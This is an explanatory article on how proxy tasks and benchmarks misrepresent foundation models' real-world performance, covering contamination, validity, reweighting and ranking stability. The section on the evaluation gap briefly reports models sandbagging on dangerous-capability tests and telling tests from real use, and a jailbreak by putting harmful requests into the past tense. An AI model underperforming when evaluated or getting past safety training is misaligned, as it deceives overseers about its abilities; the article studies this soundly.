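# Unrepresentative proxy tasks in training and evaluating foundation models

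## What proxy tasks are and why they are used

A proxy task is a task that developers use to train or test an AI model in place of the work people want it to do. Proxy tasks matter most for foundation models, which are large models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. European regulators call much the same thing a general-purpose AI model (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*). Nobody can test such a model beforehand on everything people will use it for, so exams, puzzles and mock jobs stand in for most of those uses.

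Leading models now pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by more than 100 experts. Suppose a tenant asks one of these models for help getting a deposit back. A multiple-choice exam question on deposits would give the relevant facts in a paragraph and list the right answer among the options. The tenant has forty emails, forgets to mention a promise to repaint the hall, and mainly wants to know whether the deposit is worth fighting for. A good adviser would notice the gap and ask about it. The exam score doesn't show whether a model would do this, because no question required it. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) counts certification exams among the inadequate proxies because they may measure test-taking skill more than professional competence.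 The exam is still useful, since a model that failed it would probably make a poor adviser.

The target use is the real work, setting and people that the proxy task stands for, which in this example are the tenant and their problem, with its documents and deadlines. The test environment consists of the tasks, tools, data, rules and any simulated people that a model encounters during a test. A grader decides whether an output counts as a success, and it can be a person, another model, or a program that compares answers with a key. The human baseline is the score that people get on the same test. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models.

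*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to help with serious cyberattacks. It defines proxy tasks more strictly, as concrete tasks that are feasible to test and on which performance correlates with the high-level capability. This definition assumes the correlation, which is usually in doubt. Until someone establishes it, the task may not be informative about the capability.

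### Why developers don't just use the real work

It often takes a long time to find out whether real work was done well. Gipiškis and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a quarterly business plan. The plan's quality becomes clear only after the quarter ends, and even then experts may disagree about it, since a good plan can fail through bad luck. A developer comparing fifty versions of a model can't wait a quarter to evaluate each one.

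Cost is another reason to use proxy tasks. A benchmark is cheap to run once it is built, whereas red teaming, in which people deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses, takes skilled labour every time, though it may well reveal more. The pressure to save money can also lead to one proxy being replaced with a cheaper one. *PACE* (2026) describes using a fixed selection of items from 19 existing benchmarks to predict how models would score on four tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step work with tools. The paper lists the risk that a developer who knows the selection could optimise for it without improving the model's real ability.

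Testing a model on the real task can also be risky. If the model gives the tenant bad advice, the tenant loses the money. The problem is worse for dangerous abilities, because directly testing whether a model can help build a weapon might involve asking it to do part of that work.

### What a proxy does in training and in evaluation

Training adjusts a model towards whatever scores well on the proxy task, whether or not that is what the developer intended. Bengio and colleagues describe the most basic case, in which developers may train a model to predict the next word in a text when their goal is a product that gives people accurate and helpful information. They write that these two aims "only partially align". Developers also choose proxies on purpose when they can't judge the real task well enough to train on it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers training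 models to predict the results of alignment experiments, in the hope that they will then also be able to predict whether a model will scheme once it is in use. This would require transfer, meaning that performance on the proxy task carries over to the target use. Writing is easier to train for, because people can judge it reliably enough for developers to train on their judgments directly.

In evaluation, a proxy shapes what people believe about a model but does not change the model itself. Any error is therefore in the judgment of the people who buy the model, release it or fund its successor. Such beliefs have influenced the whole field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) calls benchmarks the "rulers" of AI in both senses of the word, and describes how a neural network's win on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet in 2012 set off the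 boom in deep learning.

The two roles overlap in practice. Developers tend to keep changes that raise a benchmark score and drop those that don't, so an evaluation proxy can indirectly steer training even if no test questions enter the training data.

A test can miss a model's failures when the test and the training task resemble each other more than either resembles the target use. For example, a company might train a legal model on exam-style questions and then test it on new ones. Both sets of questions state all the relevant facts, so a model that never asks for a missing fact can do well on both. The company sees the score rise but has no sign that this habit will hurt a tenant who leaves out an important fact. Only a test that includes cases with missing facts could expose the problem.

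In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) showed something close to this by experiment. They split MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles in story form, into two halves. They then trained Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public, on reworded versions of one half and tested it on the originals of both. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on each half, but stayed flat on a related benchmark of detective mysteries. Testers would ordinarily take the gain on the half it had not trained on as proof of real improvement, because those questions were new to the model.

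That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because the detective mysteries may have been too hard to show a gain. Olmo 3 scored 28% on them, and guessing gives about 24%. But the gains mostly failed to carry over to the related tests of the other benchmarks too. The effect also appeared without heavy practice. The researchers estimated that about 4 items in 10,000 in real training data are near-equivalents of test items, and when they mixed in reworded puzzles at that rate, accuracy on the unpractised MuSR puzzles still rose by 10 to 11 points.

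One model may outscore another on a test merely because it has had more exposure to that type of task. One remedy is to give every model the same practice before the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) develops a version of this method, called train-before-test. This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't make the test more representative of the tasks people use the models for.

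### Data contamination

The extreme case of overlap is data contamination, where test material leaks into the training data. The routes Gipiškis and colleagues list include translated test questions, instructions written for the people who label the data, and benchmark questions that users type into a released model whose developer later trains on their conversations. Bengio and colleagues report that most developers don't track or disclose contamination.

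Researchers can sometimes observe directly that a model has memorized a test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have been through only the first, general stage of training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test word for word, with the correct answers, though none of this was in the input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, complete with the reference solutions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

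The researchers then recalculated the scores with every leaked question marked wrong. Averaged over 20 benchmarks, ERNIE's score fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. The adjustment is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those questions unaided. It also misses any leaked question that the model did not recite.

The same paper distinguishes leaks from "benchmaxxing", in which a developer tunes a model on examples similar to a benchmark's test questions, but not on the questions themselves. The sign of benchmaxxing is a score that drops when the tasks are changed slightly. On 89 programming tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in 83.8% of attempts at the original versions and 68.0% of attempts at versions with changed requirements or starting code. Some of that drop could be because the altered tasks are harder, rather than because of tuning.

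### Three kinds of validity

Researchers who study AI testing have borrowed vocabulary from psychologists, who faced these problems long before computer scientists did. A construct is an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence in a person or reasoning ability in a model. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) traces the formal idea of construct validity to the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl.

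Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. The GSM8K benchmark is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning with primary-school word problems. In the leak study, ERNIE reproduced 80% of GSM8K's test questions with their answers, so memorization could account for a good part of its score of 91 on the benchmark.

External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions of the test. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 benchmarks, give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that pupils sit without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model could reason correctly through every AIME problem and still make mistakes on a set of accounts, where the numbers haven't been chosen to be easy. This kind of mismatch is called distribution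 shift, a difference between the mix of cases in training or testing and the mix in use. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) explains that any inference from scores needs supporting assumptions, and that the standard inference in machine learning is from a score to performance on unseen data sampled at random. A score on a random sample of competition problems can therefore support conclusions about other competition problems, but not, by itself, about accounts.

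Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts later performance in the target use. A law firm could check it by ranking five models by exam score, using all five for six months, and then ranking them again by how many of their drafts the partners accepted. If the two rankings agree, the exam has some predictive validity for that firm. Such studies are rare. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) calls the relationship between academic benchmark scores and practical usefulness "relatively unmapped", and also asks whether a given benchmark provides any information beyond a model's general ability. An exam might predict the partners' verdicts only because strong models do well at nearly everything, in which case it measures little that is specific to law.

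*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can consistently give the same score and still leave out most of the ability it is meant to measure.

### From the target use to the published claim

Bean and colleagues break a benchmark down into a phenomenon, a task that represents it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim based on the score. This is enough to describe a test in which a model answers exam questions. If the model deals with people and uses tools, the description needs more parts, because each element of the real situation has its own substitute in the test.

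| Link | The tenant's case | The exam |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Whatever clients bring, including vague and hopeless cases | Questions that examiners chose |
| Environment | Emails, a lease, deadlines, a legal database | A paragraph of text |
| User | A worried person who leaves things out | Nobody |
| Grader | The tenant, the landlord's lawyer, perhaps a judge | An answer key |
| Human comparison | A lawyer with the file, colleagues and some time | Candidates working alone against the clock |

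A bar exam pass belongs in the right-hand column, and the claim that the model can do a lawyer's work, which is about the middle column, holds only if all five replacements are close enough. Each can fail separately and bias the result in either direction. Testing a model without a legal database may understate what it could do in an office, while grading it with an answer key that leaves out tone and tact may overstate it. A single score doesn't show how large each error is.

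### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the overall problem that performance on pre-release tests doesn't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. They don't measure the size of the gap with a single number. Their evidence stops at December 2025, so it concerns models that newer ones have since surpassed.

Part of the gap comes from benchmarks that don't measure what they are meant to. Multiple-choice questions are a common cause, because a model can often pick the right option using a shortcut, which is a pattern that gives right answers on the proxy task but not in the target use.

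Even a sound benchmark may not measure what matters in use. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models trained to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores nevertheless stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. Bengio and colleagues infer that some harms surface only in deployment. They may be right, but the researchers found these errors in a study, which suggests that a better choice of test could have caught them. A second study, in a medical setting, fits the inference more closely. Models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

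No set of tests can anticipate every way a system might fail. For example, researchers got past the safety training of some models just by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

Bengio and colleagues say that tests often seem to overstate how useful a model is in practice. Tests of dangerous abilities can instead understate what a model can do. In some experiments, models have done worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging, and it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that it didn't show it.

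## How to calculate the gap between a test score and real performance

A test score is an average over cases, so it depends on which cases the testers chose. Suppose a legal advice service sorts its work into two kinds. In a tidy case the client supplies every relevant fact, as an exam question does. In a messy case some facts are missing or buried in old emails, like the tenant's promise to repaint the hall. Call the mix of cases in the test P and the mix in the target use Q. If a(c) is the success rate on cases of kind c, and P(c) is the share of the test that they make up, the expected test score is

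score under P = sum over all kinds c of P(c) × a(c)

Expected success in the target use is the same sum with Q(c) in place of P(c).

Here is a hypothetical example. The test is 80% tidy and 20% messy, while real use is 30% tidy and 70% messy.

| | Tidy cases | Messy cases | Test score | Success in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 95% | 40% | 84% | 56.5% |
| People | 80% | 75% | 79% | 76.5% |

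The model's test score is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 40 = 84, and its success rate in use is 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 40 = 56.5. It scores 5 points higher than people on the test and 20 points lower in use, even though its success rate on each kind of case is the same in both.

The model's score falls by 27.5 points because the share of messy cases rises by 50 percentage points and the model scores 55 points lower on messy cases than on tidy ones (0.5 × 55 = 27.5). People lose only 2.5 points because they are almost as good at messy cases as at tidy ones. An unrepresentative mix is therefore most misleading about models whose performance differs greatly between the two kinds of case. In this example the model stays ahead of people as long as messy cases make up less than 30% of the work.

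A longer test wouldn't fix this. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the standard result that random error in a test score shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of test cases. But a million questions with the same 80/20 mix would only estimate the 84 more precisely.

### Correcting the score by reweighting

If the testers recorded which cases were messy and know the mix in real use, they can correct the estimate. They weight each case by Q(c)/P(c), the share of its kind in real use divided by its share in the test, so kinds of case that are too rare in the test count for more. A tidy case gets a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and a messy one gets 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. In a test of 100 cases, the model would succeed on 76 tidy cases and 8 messy ones. The weighted total is 76 × 0.375 + 8 × 3.5 = 56.5, so the estimated success rate in use is 56.5%.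 *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compares this kind of adjustment to repeating a drug trial for an age-linked disease, where researchers have to match the ages of the new patients to those in the original study.

The corrected estimate is less precise than the uncorrected score because 20 messy cases carry 70% of its weight. If the model had solved 10 of them instead of 8, which could easily happen by chance, the corrected estimate would rise from 56.5 to 63.5. The uncorrected score would rise only from 84 to 86.

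Reweighting is impossible if the test contains no messy cases, because their weight would be 0.7 divided by zero. The testers would know that the model succeeds on 95% of the tidy cases, which contributes 28.5 points to its success rate in use. They wouldn't know how it does on the other 70% of the work, so the true rate could be anywhere from 28.5% to 98.5%. To narrow that range, they would have to test some messy cases or assume how the model would handle them. A law firm has this problem if it relies on an exam that always states all the relevant facts.

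Reweighting assumes that the test's messy cases are as hard as the messy cases in real use. But a test case might leave out one fact where a real client leaves out five. Testers can sort the cases into finer categories, but then they have fewer cases in each category to estimate from.

### The domain adaptation bound

A developer may have examples of real cases without knowing the right answers to them. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, proved a limit on how badly a model can do on such cases. Their theory is about models that sort inputs into two classes, such as "worth pursuing" and "not worth pursuing". It considers a model h that belongs to a fixed set of candidate models. If err(h, P) is the share of cases in mix P that h gets wrong, then

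err(h, Q) ≤ err(h, P) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

The error rate in use is at most the error rate on the test, plus a measure of how much the mix of tasks differs between the test and real use, plus the lowest combined error rate that any single model could achieve on both.

The term ½ d(P, Q) measures how much P and Q differ. Any two candidate models disagree with each other at some rate on cases from P and at some rate on cases from Q, and ½ d(P, Q) is the largest gap between those two rates across all pairs of candidates. Estimating it doesn't require knowing the right answers. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates on P and Q that any single candidate achieves.

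The λ term matters because two sets of cases can look identical and still have different correct answers. A question about a deposit might have one correct answer in Scotland and another in Texas. If the question doesn't mention the place, no model can answer correctly for both.

In the worked example, the model's error rate on the test is 16%. Suppose the mixes differ only in their shares of tidy and messy cases. The middle term is then at most 50 points, and it reaches 50 if two candidates disagree on every messy case and no tidy ones. If some candidate makes no errors, λ is zero and the bound is 66%. The model's actual error rate in use is 43.5%, which is within the bound, but the bound only guarantees a success rate of at least 34%.

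For foundation models the guarantee is usually weaker still. Large neural networks can tell almost any two collections of text apart, which pushes the middle term towards its maximum of 100 points. Since an error rate can't exceed 100%, the bound then rules nothing out. The developer also can't calculate λ without correct answers from the target use, and a developer who had those answers could more simply measure the model's success directly. A general-purpose model has many target uses, so there isn't a single Q to sample from. The bound also assumes a choice between two labels, which doesn't fit much of what people ask for, such as advice to a tenant.

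### Why the top scorer tends to disappoint

Some of the gap comes from how people choose models. Suppose each model's score is its true ability plus an independent error, and that ability and error have equal variance, meaning that they vary by the same amount from model to model. If a buyer picks a model because it scored 3 units above average, its ability is expected to be only 1.5 units above average. The general formula, which is exact when ability and error both follow a bell curve, is

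expected ability above average = (variance of ability ÷ variance of scores) × score above average

If the variances are equal, the fraction is one half. If the error variance were a quarter of the ability variance, the fraction would be four fifths, and the expected advantage would be 2.4 units.

The highest test score tends to overstate real performance, even when no one cheats, because a high score can come from ability or from luck, and a buyer who picks the highest score selects for both. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* warns that if researchers use a test set repeatedly and keep the model with the lowest error, that error will understate the true one, "sometimes substantially". Popular test sets are often used for tens of thousands of evaluations.

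Luck matters most when models have similar scores, as they often do. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ranked 39 models. In question answering, the top model was statistically indistinguishable from 15 others, and only 2 of the 38 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were clearly different. A public authority that picked the top model for this task would be choosing among those 16 largely by chance. In summarization, however, one model was clearly the best.

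Testing the chosen model on fresh questions removes the luck from its score, but not any advantage the model has on exam-style questions in general.

### Levels and rankings

The level of a score is the number itself, such as 84%. The ranking is the order of the models by score. A law firm that has decided to buy one of five models mainly needs the ranking. A firm deciding whether to let a model advise clients unsupervised needs the level. The maintainers of a software project also need the level if they want to know how much AI-written code they could accept.

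A change in the mix of cases can change scores a lot without changing the ranking. If model A is better than model B at both tidy and messy cases, A scores higher whatever the mix. The order flips in the worked example because the model is better at tidy cases and people are better at messy ones.

### The ImageNet retest

The best-known experiment on levels and rankings is described in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had been competing on for almost a decade. CIFAR-10 uses tiny images in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. The team followed the original procedures as closely as it could. For ImageNet, it took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in a similar period, and paid online workers to pick out the ones that matched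 each label.

Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But the models' ranking hardly changed. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2% and moved from first place to third, while AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, came 64th both times.

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop. The first was bad luck in drawing the new images, but a test of 10,000 images has a margin of error of about one point, which is too small to explain the drop. The second was that years of tuning against the old test had inflated its scores. If so, the newest models' scores should have been the most inflated, and gains on the old test should have shrunk on the new one. Instead, each point gained on the old test went with about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10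 test. This doesn't rule out inflation that was the same for every model, but it is evidence against inflation that grows with newer models, which is the most worrying kind.

That left the possibility that the new images were harder. To check, the team built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of photographs. All the labels were correct, and the versions differed only in how readily workers had matched the photographs to their labels. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the version with the least agreement among workers and 2.1 points higher on the version with the most. A detail of how testers clean their data can therefore change measured accuracy as much as years of research. The 14-point swing was about as large as the spread between all the convolutional networks (the standard design for image recognition at the time) that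 the team tested, apart from AlexNet and some models tuned to match it.

The main new test was the version with the least agreement among workers. The team had tried to match the original's difficulty by choosing photographs that workers selected about as often as the old ones. Engstrom and colleagues found that this matching had gone wrong. About ten workers had judged each photograph, so the ratings were noisy, and most of the candidates on Flickr were probably less clear than the photographs in ImageNet. A high rating was therefore more likely to be due to chance for a new photograph than for an old one.

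Two piles of coins illustrate the problem. One pile is rigged to land heads every time, and the other is fair. If every coin is flipped ten times, a few of the fair ones will land heads on all ten flips. Their results look just like those of the rigged coins, but about half of their next flips will be tails. The same selection effect makes a top-scoring model perform worse than its test score suggests.

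When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each photograph, the workers selected the old photographs 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%. After correcting for the bias, the researchers could explain all but about 3.6 (± 1.5) points of the 11.7-point drop. Reweighting can have the same problem, because if testers use a noisy measure to sort cases into tidy and messy, the correction will remove only part of the mismatch.

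Recht and colleagues also offered a simple model of why the order survived, though they stressed that it was only an illustration. Each image has a single difficulty and each model has a single skill, s. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the function that gives the share of a standard bell curve lying below a given value. Suppose that all images are equally hard, with a difficulty of 0. Models with skills of 1 and 0.5 then get 84% and 69% of them right. If the difficulty rises to 0.5, they get 69% and 50%. Harder images lower every accuracy, but the more skilled model always stays ahead. The tidy and messy cases don't fit this picture, because no single skill number can make the model better at one kind and people better at the other.

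### Hardt's case for trusting rankings

Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, draws on results like these in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026). He concludes more broadly that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks. According to Quanta Magazine, he considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable.

In an essay with the same title, written for the website of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt asks how the field made real progress even though researchers didn't lock their test sets away, as statistical theory required. They put the test sets online and competed on them for years, which should have made the scores worthless. Hardt argues that model rankings carried over from one dataset to another, even though the score levels didn't. Models that did better on CIFAR-10 generally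 did better on ImageNet, and those that did better on ImageNet generally did better elsewhere.

Salaudeen and Hardt ran a harder test of this in *ImageNot* (2024). They built a dataset of noisy web images that was the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as they could make it. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy on the new dataset was also a good predictor of how well a model would do after further training on CIFAR-10.

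In that experiment every design learned from the same data, but developers of language models choose their own, and some include much more material that resembles the tests than others do. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) raises this objection to Hardt, arguing that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. Hardt largely agrees, and Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argued that differences in how much test-like material models train on may explain why whole families of models appear to lead.

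*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) ranked 61 language models on 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average tau between benchmarks was 0.52, so, ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 76% of the time. Even the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, agreed only slightly more than average, with a tau of 0.55.

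The researchers then repeated the comparison with train-before-test, giving every model the same practice on each benchmark's training questions before testing it. The average tau rose to 0.76, or agreement on about 88% of pairs, and tau for the two mathematics benchmarks rose to 0.84. A single underlying factor now explained 86% of the variation in scores, close to the one-skill account that Recht and colleagues had suggested. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* also brought the GSM8K and MathQA rankings closer together, using one example and the test's own questions instead of a separate training set.

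This is good evidence that unequal practice causes much of the disagreement, but weaker evidence about which model a tenant should use. The models had at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), far fewer than the leading systems, and most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice. The improved rankings also reflect how good each model could become after further training. But a tenant who opens a chatbot gets the model as released, and the average agreement for models as released was only 0.52. Zhang and colleagues accept that testing models as they are is still useful for judging whether they are ready for use.

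Hardt's essay describes a further problem, which affects leaderboards that combine many tasks into one ranking. Suppose a leaderboard averages each model's rank at drafting, research and negotiation. Model A beats model B at drafting and research but loses to it at negotiation, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Then two weak models join. They come last at drafting and research but finish between B and A at negotiation, which drops A to fourth on that task. A's average rank becomes 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular leaderboards can reorder the top contenders in this way, and that combined rankings become more sensitive to irrelevant changes as the tasks become more varied.

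### Objections to relying on rankings

Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* accepts that a benchmark can point researchers in the right direction even when its absolute scores are wrong, but calls the ImageNet retest "a proof of possibility, not a theorem about benchmarks". The ranking of models held under one kind of change, a fresh and harder set of images for the same task. It might not hold if some developers train for the test, if models find ways to score well without doing the task, or if most models are close to the maximum score.

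Koyejo also points out that the mistakes harm different people. A developer who follows a misleading ranking wastes a training run. If an unready system passes a test meant to show it is safe to release, the harm falls on its users. A regulator deciding on a release needs to know whether the system is good enough, and even a perfect ranking can't show that, because the best of five models may still be bad at legal work.

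*Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) argues that benchmark questions aren't a random sample of problem types, so a high score means little without evidence of predictive validity. Fodor compares benchmarks to IQ tests, where coaching raises people's scores but makes them less predictive of performance on other tasks. This is also a problem for rankings if some models have had more coaching than others. His examples of what models can't do come from systems that newer ones have long surpassed, but his point about coaching doesn't depend on them.

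The evidence for stable rankings is also of little use for comparing models with people, because it comes mostly from neural networks that have a lot in common. Recht and colleagues noticed that the convolutional networks they tested made many of the same errors on CIFAR-10, so harder images would tend to lower all their scores in similar ways. People make different errors, so a claim that a model has beaten humans can fail when the cases change, as in the worked example.

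The studies by Recht, Hardt and their colleagues compare one test with another, so they don't show that the model at the top of a benchmark will also be the best at the job. To show that, researchers need to compare test scores with results from the target use, as robotics researchers do when they calculate correlations between simulated and real trials.

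## What models learn when the training task differs from the real one

In the worked example, the model succeeded on 95% of tidy cases but only 40% of messy ones. Differences like this usually come from training, because many habits can be good enough for the training task. Some would also help the tenant with the lost deposit, but others fail as soon as a client leaves out a fact.

### Next-word prediction

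A language model is first trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given part of a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model to give the actual next token a higher probability. Any text can be used for this without human labeling, because it already contains the correct next tokens.

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, compared people with models on this task. Sixty participants guessed passages of web text one token at a time, seeing the correct token after each guess. They got 29% of the tokens right, while GPT-3 got 56%. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has about 1,400 times fewer parameters than GPT-3, did better than every participant. Practice made little difference. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, roughly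 five hours' work, and still scored between 26% and 32%.

Part of the gap may exist because the participants hadn't studied how software splits words into tokens. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. But this filter also removed many rare names, on which models outperform people, so it's unclear how much of the change was due to the splitting.

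Guessing the likeliest token isn't quite what models train for, because they have to give probabilities. The usual measure of how well they do so is perplexity:

perplexity = 2^L, where L is the average of −log₂ p(actual next token)

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the actual next token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, which is equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

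Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so in a second experiment the researchers showed people two candidates at a time and asked how likely each was to be the real next token. The researchers could calculate a probability from these comparisons. Suppose the real next word is "hall", and a participant thinks it is twice as likely as "kitchen" and four times as likely as "garden", with no other words possible. The participant's probability for "hall" is then 1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/4), or about 57%. The researchers drew the alternatives from the model GPT-2 small and weighted them to account for the tokens they hadn't asked about.

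People again did worse than small models. This result is shakier than the first because it depends on how well people can express confidence as a percentage. The website offered only eleven levels of confidence, and some participants found the scoring hard to understand.

Models were therefore already superhuman at their training task in 2022, yet people wrote more coherent text than GPT-2 did. Shlegeris and colleagues explain this by the difference between the tasks. Someone writing an email needs only one sensible next sentence, while a predictor has to spread its probability over everything the writer might plausibly have put, including details whose absence no reader would notice. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cautions that models may have outpredicted people partly because they store more general knowledge, and that a good predictor may still be poor at planning.

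A model could thus do better than humans on the training task and still write worse than they do. Later models that write well started from the same task, so it didn't rule out good writing. But prediction can also conflict with good advice. If many web pages repeat the same mistake about deposits, a model lowers its prediction error by repeating it.

### A model that predicts orbits without the law of gravity

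In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict where a planet would be but not explain why. Isaac Newton's law of gravity later explained the ellipses and also applied to problems unrelated to orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns the law behind them.

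Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and turned the positions of each sun and its planets into a sequence of tokens. They trained a transformer, the standard design for language models, to predict the next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems it hadn't trained on, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 means no error).

To find out what the model had learned, the researchers looked at how it generalized from a little new information. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4 and 6 will probably expect 8, although other continuations are possible. A learner's tendency to prefer some generalizations over others is its inductive bias, so the researchers call their method an inductive bias probe.

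In Newtonian physics, a planet's future depends on the state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. The researchers invented a quantity that depended only on the state, trained the model further on a few examples of it, and recorded what the model predicted for other orbits. They repeated this with 100 such sets of examples. If what the model had learned was organized around the state, its predictions should have been similar for orbits in similar states. Instead, they were often similar for orbits in very different states and different for orbits in nearly the same state.

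The researchers also tested the model on gravity directly. Newton's law says that the force between a sun and a planet is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers gave the model the true forces for 1% of the observations in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all of them nonsensical. Three didn't include distance at all. When the researchers did the same with a comparison model that received the true state as its input, they recovered Newton's law every time.

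That comparison put the transformer at a disadvantage, because it had to infer the masses from the movements, and a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit. But this doesn't explain why distance is missing, since distance can be calculated directly from the positions the model was trained on.

A second experiment, with the board game Othello, gives a better idea of what the model learns instead. Vafa and colleagues trained models to predict the next move in a game from the moves so far. About 90% of the models' top predictions were legal moves. For Othello the state is the position on the board, and the probe has two parts:

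respecting state = how often the model gives the same answer for two games that have reached the same board

distinguishing state = how often it gives different answers for two games that have reached different boards

On scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. An identical transformer never trained on Othello moves scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves therefore made the transformer no better at recognizing equivalent games and worse at telling different boards apart.

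When models confused boards, those boards tended to have the same legal next moves. When the researchers trained a model to write out the whole board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. It had kept about as much of the board as its training task required. This matters if someone later uses the model for another task, such as working out who is ahead. Models that did better on the probe also did better when the researchers trained them on tasks of that kind.

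The results show that nearly perfect prediction is weak evidence that a model has learned a law. They don't show that a large language model trained on physics textbooks lacks the law of gravity, because these were small models trained only on orbits or games. More data of the same kind may not help, since the orbit model had already trained on 20 billion tokens. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) treats the reason for the failure as an open question. One clue is an earlier experiment, cited by Vafa and colleagues, in which researchers built Newton's laws of motion into a network's design, trained it on orbits, and recovered the law of gravity from it.

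### How a model picks up a shortcut

The textbook example of a shortcut is a model that recognizes cows by the grass they stand on. Suppose researchers train a model to tell cows from camels using 1,000 photographs. In 950 of them, the cow is on grass or the camel is on sand. In the other 50, the backgrounds are swapped.

Training strengthens whatever helps the model get the label right. Colour is easier to learn than an animal's shape, because a green background fills much of the picture and looks similar in every photograph, while a cow can face any direction or stand half behind a fence. The model therefore tends to learn the background early, which is enough to reach 95% accuracy. After that, only the 50 exceptions produce large errors, so training does little to push the model towards learning shapes, and it may simply memorize those 50 photographs.

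The researchers then test the model on new photographs from the same collection. Again 95% of the animals are on their usual background, so the model scores about 95%. But if the model relies on the background alone, it will label a cow on a beach as a camel. Its accuracy will then fall to 60% for a customer whose photographs show only 60% of the animals on their usual background.

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports that a commercial image-recognition service correctly labelled cows photographed in alpine pastures but missed or mislabelled cows photographed on a beach.

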